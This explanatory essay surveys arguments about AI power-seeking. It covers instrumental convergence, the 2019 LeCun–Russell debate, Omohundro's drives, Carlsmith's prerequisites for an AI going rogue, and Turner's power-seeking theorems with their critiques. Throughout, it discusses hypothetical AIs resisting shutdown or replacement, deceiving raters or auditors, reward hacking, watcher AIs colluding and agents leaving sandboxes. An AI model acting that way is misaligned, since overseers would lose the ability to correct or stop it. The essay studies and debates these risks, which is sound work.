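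Training may provide that reason. One common method uses a *reward model*, which gives higher scores to answers it predicts people would prefer. Engineers then train the main system to produce answers that score well. Another commenter pointed out that engineers build the reward model from a language model that has already learned from text, so the reward model starts with everything the language model knows about people. The system's understanding therefore already helps shape its goals.

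According to a further comment, this might not be enough, because every goal, including the wrong ones, becomes easier to describe in terms of a system's picture of the world as that picture improves. A system that understands honesty very well will also understand what sounds honest to the people who rate its answers. The goals of being honest and sounding honest would both earn high scores as long as the raters can't tell the difference. Better understanding therefore doesn't determine the important question of whether training favors the intended goal over other goals that score well.

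The function also has to remain accurate when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. Carlsmith describes the worry that two measures can agree in familiar cases but disagree in extreme ones. GPT-4 might judge ordinary outcomes as well as a person does, yet give a high score to some strange outcome that no person has considered. The machine that measures happiness by counting smiles has this problem. Carlsmith adds that supporters need to say much more about when and why the measures would disagree. Barnett thinks human-level judgment is a reasonable standard, because the wish in Yudkowsky's story only had to capture the judgments an ordinary person would make.

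Yudkowsky has a different objection to using a language model's moral views as the goal of a superintelligence. He would rather give a superintelligence goals such as having little impact on the world or accepting correction, and he says a model cannot learn these from human writing because they are not part of everyday human life. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people do write about such ideas and that accepting correction largely builds on the idea of continuing to do what certain people say. Whether a model's grasp of these ideas would hold up in unfamiliar situations is still unknown.

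### Thorstad's chat with GPT-4o

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm.

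Thorstad uses this chat to argue against the assumption that a future AI would need to be given its goals as crude formulas, and the chat supports him on that point. Like a sensible assistant, GPT-4o treated a badly worded goal as a request from someone who also cared about other things. This gives good reason to abandon the view that a superintelligence would be unable to see what is wrong with the tumor plan.

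But the reply "knows but doesn't care" predicts the same answer, since a machine that understood people would know what to say. A machine that intended to give people tumors would also have a reason to deny it. Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper that revealing its plans would hardly help a system that wanted to disempower humanity. There is no reason to suspect GPT-4o of hiding such an intention, but its answer alone could not rule that out.

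Another difference is that Russell's system actually has the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, whereas Thorstad only described a goal to GPT-4o. Training had already taught GPT-4o to give helpful and harmless answers, so its replies are weak evidence of how a system that had the goal would act.

Even so, a model's answers about an instruction are some evidence of how it will act on one. A language model used as an agent reads its instructions and works out what to do in much the same way as it works out an answer. A model that immediately recognizes why the tumor plan is wrong is less likely to adopt it carelessly. The chat is therefore better evidence against accidents from badly worded instructions than against accidents from bad training.

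A more direct test would give the model a real task, the tools to do it, and a harmful shortcut that would improve its score. The instructions would not mention the shortcut. Researchers could separately ask the same model whether taking the shortcut would be wrong. If it said yes but took the shortcut during the task, it would know what people meant without acting on it. Experiments in which a model learns during a task that it will be replaced are closer to this test than a chat is.

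*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. That is possible, but it leaves unclear what behavior would be evidence of safety. One of Barnett's critics was more specific. He thinks current language models do care about our preferences, but not robustly enough, and he said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters.

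## Instrumental convergence as a reason, not an urge for power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason a machine with a harmless goal might not leave people alone. Many readers take it to mean that intelligent machines will develop a survival instinct or a will to dominate. They object that machines have no such feelings, because machines did not evolve and nobody would build the feelings in.

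The instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on an AI feeling an urge for power. Suppose a student needs a library book for an essay, and the library closes at five. She has a reason to get there by five, even though she has no instinct about libraries, and the reason disappears once she has handed in the essay. Bostrom claims that survival and resources are useful in the same way, but for far more goals.

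News reports often describe AI in terms of urges. Fortune (2025) summarized the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as warning that AI will become "power-hungry", and Slashdot covered models that sabotaged a shutdown mechanism under the headline "AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say". A reader who knows the thesis only from such reports could easily think it is about what machines feel.

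### The 2019 debate

In September 2019, several leading AI researchers argued publicly on Facebook about whether AI systems would seek power. The debate followed a post by Yann LeCun sharing *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is an adaptation like horns and doesn't itself produce a desire to dominate. They also argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored it, and AI systems have not been through natural selection. They add that orangutans are highly intelligent but mostly live alone, and that dominance seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

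Bostrom agrees with much of this. He writes that an artificial mind need not care about injury, reproduction or reputation for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree", and that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival. The article is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to behave like computer villains in films, but it misreads Bostrom, who argues that an agent would have a reason to survive in order to achieve its other goals.

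In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, commenter Elliot Olds raised the point first, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible in the stock market. The AI would resist shutdown because it can't make money while it is off.

Stuart Russell then described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. The robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. A person might switch it off before it succeeds, but it has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere.

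Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 if it leaves him alone and 1 if it presses the button. It would press the button even if the chance were one in a million, but only because it loses no points by pressing. If pressing delayed the coffee and so reduced its value by 0.05 points, the robot would get 0.95 and would do better to leave him alone. In general, it presses the button only if the probability of interference is greater than the number of points it would lose by pressing.

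Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, asked LeCun to respond to Russell. LeCun summarized the argument accurately and said that he understood it. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave several reasons:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct" disappears and people can turn it off.
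- Competent designers would put safeguards in the objective, and would include a way to add more when the machine behaved badly.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

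Apart from the word "instinct", LeCun's point about delivered coffee fits Bostrom's thesis, since an instrumental reason should disappear when the goal is complete. The point doesn't apply to Olds's stock market AI, which can always make more money. LeCun's other points are substantive objections about what engineers will build and whether people could stop a dangerous machine. Russell's model doesn't cover either question.

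Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution. He argued that real people might retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could just put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he had described only one case in which attacking the person was optimal, to show that the robot needed no emotions to do it. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but a strange choice.

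Zador misread Russell if he thought he was refuting the model, but he was right that the model does not show how often real machines would have a reason to attack people.

### Whether safeguards would be enough

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which he considered true, but he argued that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In the coffee example, a designer could subtract 1,000 points for harming anyone. The robot would then leave the person unharmed, but it could still gain 0.01 points by locking the kitchen door so that he couldn't reach the switch. The designer could add a penalty for locking doors, but would then have to think of the next way the robot could keep him from the switch. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies have strong incentives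 to sell AI before it is safe enough.

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share our values, though she accepted that giving them the right values is still a research challenge. Russell answered that people do it all the time, as when social media companies choose posts to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as the ordinary correction of a mistake.

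By the end, LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. He thought they disagreed about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that has a bad objective, is extremely powerful and cannot be changed. He expected AI to be easier to control than people because engineers can modify its objective directly. Instrumental convergence is relevant here too, because a machine pursuing its present goal has a reason to stop engineers from changing that goal. LeCun's remedy would work only if the machine allowed the change or could not prevent it.

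Bengio was hopeful about aligning AI, but he thought more powerful agents would find it easier to exploit flaws in their objectives, would do more damage, and would leave people less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

LeCun suggested that if AI became clever enough to defeat our attempts to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them for us. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, judges them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that the method fails if the discriminator never changes. The first network then learns to produce a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts.

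LeCun has kept the same position. In 2025 he proposed building AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as calling these guardrails "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives". He therefore thinks machines will have instincts if designers install them.

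In 2019 LeCun had also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. By October 2026, journalists were asking him about AI agents that had gone rogue. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he remained unworried, and *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed leaks in sandboxes, the isolated environments where developers run AI systems. A leak would explain how an agent could get out, but not why it would choose to.

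### Turner's review

At the time of the debate, the AI researcher Alex Turner was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Writing as TurnTrout in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he calls the exchange "really, really confused". He objects to the inference in the article's subtitle that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Evolution can produce such an instinct, but this does not show that nothing else can. He also credits LeCun and Zador with a good question about why people, who choose an AI's objective, would have to choose one that rewards seeking power.

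Turner thinks both sides should have connected their arguments by specifying the environment and the kinds of objective an AI might have, and then debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy. Russell had shown that it is best for one objective in one environment, and LeCun was claiming that designers would rarely choose such an objective, but neither estimated this probability.

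Turner also mentions a second version of the question, how likely an AI is to learn to seek power. He later added a warning that his review had wrongly treated reward functions as specifying goals. Engineers could reward a robot for fetching coffee and end up with one that cares about something else or never compares outcomes at all, and Russell's calculation would not predict that robot's behavior.

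### Omohundro's drives and the off switch

Supporters of the thesis are partly to blame for the talk of instincts. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to improve themselves and protect their goals, among others. It defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the word did not refer to a feeling. But in a talk that year, Omohundro called them "analogous to human drives" and said that a chess robot would act like a human sociopath obsessed with chess (*AGI-08 Talk*, transcript published 2009).

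Bostrom explains in a footnote why he avoids the word "drive". It is short and evocative, but it suggests that instrumental goals affect an AI the way psychological drives affect people, as a tug that willpower can sometimes resist. People wouldn't normally say that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return. People file because it is useful, and they would stop without a struggle if it no longer were.

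In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complains about being misread and lists objections he has heard, including that he was "anthropomorphizing" and that his argument applies only to systems that evolved. He answers, without appealing to emotion or evolution, that a system with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies instrumental convergence to a common reply to worries about AI, that people can always switch it off. He asks readers to imagine this from the viewpoint of a robot that values only winning chess games. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. If it expects a person to keep trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently.

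Someone who says "just switch it off" may be assuming that the machine would have no reason to resist, which overlooks the instrumental convergence thesis. Or they may mean that the machine could not prevent it, a substantive objection that is often right. A chess robot that can move only its arm has a reason to keep people away from the plug but no way to do so. The objection is weaker against a system that can predict when people will try to switch it off and can copy itself to other computers.

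The qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" leaves room for engineers to build machines that let people switch them off. Omohundro thinks this is harder than it looks. In his talk, he imagined programmers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, and suggested that it might build another system to do the work. But in 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values is extremely hard. His main remedy in 2013 was to put prosocial terms in the utility function and to create laws that machines would have to obey. LeCun's safeguard terms are much the same idea, so he and Omohundro disagree more about how much work the remedy needs than about the remedy itself.

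### When the reason is weak or absent

It overstates instrumental convergence to say that every intelligent agent will seek power, whatever it wants. Russell came close to saying this in a magazine interview that LeCun quoted in the debate, when Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. Omohundro admits that this is false for what he calls perverse goals, such as turning yourself off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one could take control.

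Bostrom's formal statement refers only to "a wide range" of goals and situations, although he introduces it with the stronger remark that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of the same things. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the formal statement moves from the claim that certain things would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. A sports car would help many people get to work faster, but most of them do not buy one.

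Bostrom gives conditions that help to fill this gap, though he scatters them through his paper and its footnotes. Four are especially important:

- The agent's goal reaches some way into the future. An agent that cares only about the next second gains nothing by surviving for a year.
- Resources are cheap to acquire and use. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make them so, because a single spacecraft that copies itself could eventually colonize much of the universe. Agents without such technology may find that more resources are not worth the cost.
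- Rivals are weak. An agent may find that others already hold everything within reach, and Bostrom says that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful competitors would change an agent's reasons.
- None of the agent's final values forbids the means. Bostrom mentions an agent whose values require it to abstain from developing certain technologies.

He also discusses exceptions for particular instrumental goals. Improved thinking is usually useful, but an agent with access to reliable expert advice might not need it. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy.

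Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such AIs would be less likely than more powerful ones to win a conflict, and so less inclined to start one. Shulman argues that the important question is how much an AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict.

A modest goal can still meet all of Bostrom's conditions. He imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use matter from other star systems to build defenses for the planet and computers to work out how to run it better. If expansion took almost no resources, even a slight improvement would be reason enough to expand.

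### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Like the agent with a goal of exactly one million, it would keep checking its work, and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

Suppose success is worth 1 point, and the agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded. Each check finds and fixes 90% of any remaining faults. The first check reduces the doubt from 1% to 0.1%, which adds 0.009 points to the agent's expected utility. The second adds 0.0009 points and the third adds 0.00009. The additions never reach zero, so if the agent loses nothing by checking, it never stops.

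Now suppose each check carries a penalty of a millionth of a point. The fourth check adds 0.000009 points and is worth doing, but the fifth would add only 0.0000009, so the agent stops after four. This tiny penalty reduces an unlimited demand for resources to a very small one. A small risk can have the same effect: the agent would also stop after four if taking more resources created even a one in a million chance that angry people would destroy the paperclips.

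Bostrom states the assumption about cost: the agent would behave this way "if there were no relevant cost". The example also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that only needed to be 99.9% sure would stop after one check. Finally, the example assumes that the agent has no other goal that would be a better use of its time. If it wanted a tidy workshop as well as 32 paperclips, it might stop checking and clean the workshop instead.

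Most real actions have some downside, so the example does not show that most agents with small goals would try to take over the universe.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Carlsmith has since written that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he describes three groups of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in ways its designers did not intend.

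The agency prerequisites concern how the AI chooses its actions. It must be able to make plans and judge them by some criteria. Its plans must also determine its behavior, which may not be true of a language model even if it can write plans. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Finally, one of the plans it considers must involve going rogue, so it has to understand how it could gain power and what power would be good for.

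To meet the motivation prerequisites, the AI must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Carlsmith mentions an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into other computers might help it in principle, but it may not have time.

The incentive prerequisites are met only if going rogue is the AI's best option overall. He compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money in those circumstances, dislikes lying and stealing, and fears failure.

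Suppose a woman values her present life at 100 points, life on the run with stolen money at 150, and a failed theft at −200. The theft has a 50% chance of success, and lying and stealing subtract 30 points whether or not she succeeds. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−200) − 30 = −55 points, compared with 100 for her present life, so she stays honest. The money would be useful to her, as instrumental convergence would predict, but not nearly useful enough to make the theft worthwhile.

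If she were certain to succeed, the theft would be worth 150 − 30 = 120 points, and she would steal. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 94%. A stronger conscience could still stop her. If lying and stealing took away 60 points instead of 30, even a theft that was certain to succeed would be worth only 90.

Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why earlier writers found it natural to expect AI to take over. They usually imagined a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to achieve complete world domination. If it could do this easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method that none of its values ruled out. Even a weak preference for more power could then be enough to make it choose takeover. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion using formal methods. He finds some truth in instrumental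 convergence but thinks it may often be of limited use for prediction, because it isn't always possible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He finds it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce AI agents that meet something close to the agency and motivation prerequisites, but he thinks it is much less clear that they will meet the incentive prerequisites.

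### Three agents

The table applies Carlsmith's prerequisites to a chess program, an assistant with an hour to repair a website, and an AI that manages a company for five years.

| Prerequisite | Chess program | One-hour assistant | Company manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes plans and follows them | Yes, for chess moves | Yes | Yes |
| Considers ways to gain power | No | It could | It could |
| Cares about outcomes in the world | No, only about positions on the board | Yes, a working website | Yes, the company's growth |
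| Cares for long enough | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Does better by going rogue | Does not arise | Rarely | Depends on its values and options |

An ordinary chess program plans better than any human player, but it plans only chess moves. It can't decide to protect its power supply, because nothing in its model of the game represents one. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) reads Omohundro as claiming that AI systems "of the kind we already have" are dangerous goal seekers. If that was his claim, chess programs are counterexamples. His chess robot differs from them because it can represent plugs, banks and people. But Omohundro also wrote that the drives apply to any system trying to accomplish something, even bacteria, so he is partly responsible for the confusion.

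The assistant knows about servers and passwords and may well think of using them. If it cares only about having the website working within the hour, it has no use for a fortune it could spend next year. It could still do smaller-scale harm, such as using a password it was not supposed to have to save ten minutes, but Bostrom's thesis gives little reason to expect harm on a larger scale.

An AI that does short tasks may still have long-term goals. Carlsmith warns that training could give an AI a concern with no time limit, such as interpreting harmlessness to include preventing harm in the distant future. An assistant with that concern might see even a one-hour task as a chance to gain influence it could use later.

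The company manager is the most worrying of the three. A goal such as five years of growth gives it time to acquire power and use it. Its job also requires some kinds of power, since it has to raise money and win customers, so its designers have to make it dislike only the kinds they didn't intend, such as secret control of the company's accounts.

Suppose the board decides to replace the AI manager after two years. If the AI cares about the company and expects its successor to do equally well, it has little reason to resist. If it expects its successor to do worse, it has some reason to resist, but it must weigh this against the chance that auditors will catch it and any reluctance to deceive the board. Carlsmith recommends working on both what an AI wants and what it can do. Societies similarly prevent crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult.

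One way to limit the manager's options is to have other AI systems watch it, as LeCun proposed in 2019. Carlsmith thinks this could help but would leave people dependent on the watchers, which might cooperate with the manager or go rogue themselves. He thinks this problem can be partly solved because many of the watchers' tasks, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in code, do not require long-term goals. Companies could give these tasks to systems more like the one-hour assistant.

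## How much power-seeking has been proved

No theorem shows that advanced AI will seek power, though some people believe mathematicians have proved it. Thorstad, a critic, describes a group of "power-seeking theorems" as attempts to prove it. In a draft essay for The Roots of Progress, a writer who argues against being too worried about power-seeking AI sums up instrumental convergence as "There are no safe goals", which no theorem shows either.

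Most of the theorems build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), published at a conference in 2021. They caution at the end that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. But their title encourages the stronger reading, as does their remark that agents of the kind they study "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

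### The theorem in steps

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of *states*, such as the rooms a robot can be in. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. Each state has its own reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An *optimal policy* earns the agent at least as much reward over time as any other.

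A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so the agent loses nothing by passing briefly through a bad state and looks for the best place to end up.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure how much power a state gives, they take many possible reward functions, work out the most reward an agent could collect from that state under each one, and average the results:

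POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't control where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the larger of two rewards averages 2/3. With three states, the average rises to 3/4.

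The word "most" also has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which number, in every possible way. An action "tends to be optimal" if it is best under at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is, whichever reward function they started with.

Suppose that going left leads to one place and going right leads to three, and that the agent can't go back. If a reward function makes left best, swapping the reward on the left with one of the rewards on the right makes right best. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a matching one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. The full theorem covers more complicated environments, provided that the options on the right include a relabelled copy of the options on the left.

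An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will, for most reward functions, avoid ending up in any one particular state. Turner and colleagues point out that this applies to a spot in the middle of a room as much as to shutdown. But a robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way to somewhere else, and it can't do that with shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

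### One shutdown state and three rooms

A robot in a hallway can shut down permanently or settle in the kitchen, the workshop or the garden. It is designed only to maximize its long-run average reward, and the rewards for these four options are independent random numbers from the same distribution. Each option is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best 1 time in 4.

Counting relabelled reward functions gives the same answer. If the rewards are 10, 6, 5 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it on a room.

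Now suppose an engineer redraws shutdown as five states that differ only in the color of a light on the inactive robot. If these five states and the other three all have independent random rewards, one of the shutdown states is best 5 times in 8. Most reward functions now favor shutting down, although the engineer has only described shutdown in more detail.

| How the engineer describes the choice | How often shutting down is best |
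|---|---|
| One shutdown state and three rooms, all independent | 1 in 4 |
| Five shutdown states and three rooms, all independent | 5 in 8 |
| Five shutdown states that always share one reward, and three independent rooms | 1 in 4 |
| One shutdown state, and three rooms that always share one reward | 1 in 2 |
| Any of these, with a reward that ranks shutdown highest | Always |

The result depends on which differences between states could matter to the robot's goal. If the color of its light never matters, the five shutdown states should count as one, and if the room it is in never matters, the three rooms should also count as one.

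The last row does not contradict the theorem. Six of the 24 reward functions rank shutdown highest, and an engineer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can choose one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

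Seeking power is not always the best choice within the model either. In one example, a route that leaves three final states open gives the agent more power (3/4) than a route that leaves only two of them open (2/3). But the more powerful route is best only 1 time in 3, because it is a detour to two of its three final states.

### Agents that are not optimal

People often object that real systems never find optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli answered this objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They replaced optimality with a weaker condition, which is that changing some parameter, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes. Any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes meets this condition.

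The robot in the hallway shows why optimality matters so little. Suppose it picks the state with the highest reward 70% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Across all 24 assignments of rewards, it still shuts down 1 time in 4 on average. A robot that always picked the lowest reward would do the same. This rate changes only if the robot's behavior doesn't follow the rewards when the engineer shuffles them, for example because it always shuts down at ten o'clock.

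This answers the complaint about optimality well, but the argument still relies on counting possible outcomes. Knowing that someone could aim a system at many outcomes does not tell us which ones its developers will aim it at.

Turner has since strongly criticized how people use these results. He says the 2021 paper, like his review of the 2019 debate, wrongly treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to get. In his view, reward in modern training mainly controls how much each experience changes the network. He has joked that his two papers made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. He still finds the mathematics beautiful, and thinks the later paper has some chance of applying to realistic agents. He still worries about AI, but mostly about people misusing it or deliberately building agents to carry out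 large projects.

### Three strengths of the claim

Even a perfect theorem about what is useful would leave much of the risk argument unproved. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many goals and in many situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
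3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Few people dispute Goal Realization, though Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

An argument for Goal Pursuit has to account for what the agent would have to give up and for its other goals. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

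Some people have told Gallow that acquiring power would have far fewer downsides for a superintelligence. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right that an agent might hate acquiring power. But some downsides shrink as technology improves, whatever the agent wants. For example, a machine that can build a power station with half the steel has more steel left for everything else.

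An argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has to show how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a mild pursuit of power. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

The usual argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems would pursue their goals even if people lost power as a result. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment would not be enough, and describes two kinds that might be. An agent might care far too little about people losing power, for example by counting it as a loss of 1 point instead of a billion. Or it might overvalue something else, such as paperclips. If it counted people losing power as a loss of 1,000 points but valued each paperclip at 1 point,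 a million extra paperclips would easily outweigh the loss.

Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow to catastrophic size in systems with much broader training. His opponents can reply that a small error could be enough in some cases, because under Carlsmith's incentive prerequisites, an agent that could take over easily and safely would need only a weak preference for doing so.

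### Dreamland and two other challenges

Thorstad also makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad calls one of them *premise shifting*. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, and a system can avoid shutdown without trying to rule anyone. He thinks the result is more useful for answering people who say we could just switch off an AI that was already trying to take over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from anyone else. By their definition, an agent that wanted to save the whales would have more power if it were better placed to save them.

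A defender can try to fill the gap with Omohundro's example of a chess robot, which has a reason to stop anyone who keeps trying to unplug it. Thorstad agrees that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether they would see it that way depends on how people behave, what other protection is available, and how strongly the machine's goals favor staying on, none of which the theorem covers.

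His objection about *threat durability* is that the problem might be easy to fix. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between any two states but can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem, going to Dreamland is then the best choice under most reward functions.

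Thorstad argues that supporters of the theorem have two replies, both of which weaken their case. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them all about equally. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, so they can no longer argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

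The second reply is still the better one. A supporter can say that we should count only differences that agents are likely to care about, and that the real world contains far more of these than any number of imaginary flocks of sheep. This is plausible, and it explains why the five colored lights seem like an unfair example. But it replaces a mathematical premise with a claim about what AI systems will care about, and that claim needs its own evidence.

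Thorstad calls his remaining objection *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values don't influence it. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Half of the ways to assign these two numbers to the two acts favor robbery. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 assignments favor some crime. But the extra options don't make him more dangerous, and he doesn't think he ended up with decent values just by luck.

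Turner and colleagues could answer that nobody has raised an AI as Thorstad's parents raised him, and that designers make mistakes. The number of alternatives can matter if each one adds a separate chance of error. Suppose engineers intend shutdown to have the highest reward, but each other state has an independent 1% chance of accidentally being given a higher one. The chance of at least one such error is about 3% with three other states and about 95% with 300.

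But a trained system's errors are probably not independent. A system that has learned a general aversion to harming people may get all 300 cases right, while one that has learned the wrong idea may get most of them wrong. Thorstad notes that the model doesn't include learning or training, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow concedes more to the risk argument than Thorstad does. He supposes that a superintelligent agent named Sia has desires drawn at random, and asks whether being rational would make her likely to do what Bostrom expects.

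Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out. He assumes that all the numbers have the same expected value, that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that learning some of them reveals nothing about the rest. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, if her only options are "take over the world" and "go home", she is equally likely to choose either.

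He does find three biases:

- When she has more than two options, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages are less often extremely high than single numbers are. In one of his illustrations, three options that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
- She is more likely to keep her desires than to change them in many simple cases. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly choose *a*. If the three possible results are equally likely to be the one she likes best, she keeps her desires 2 times in 3. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires her to keep them, but Gallow claims only a tendency.
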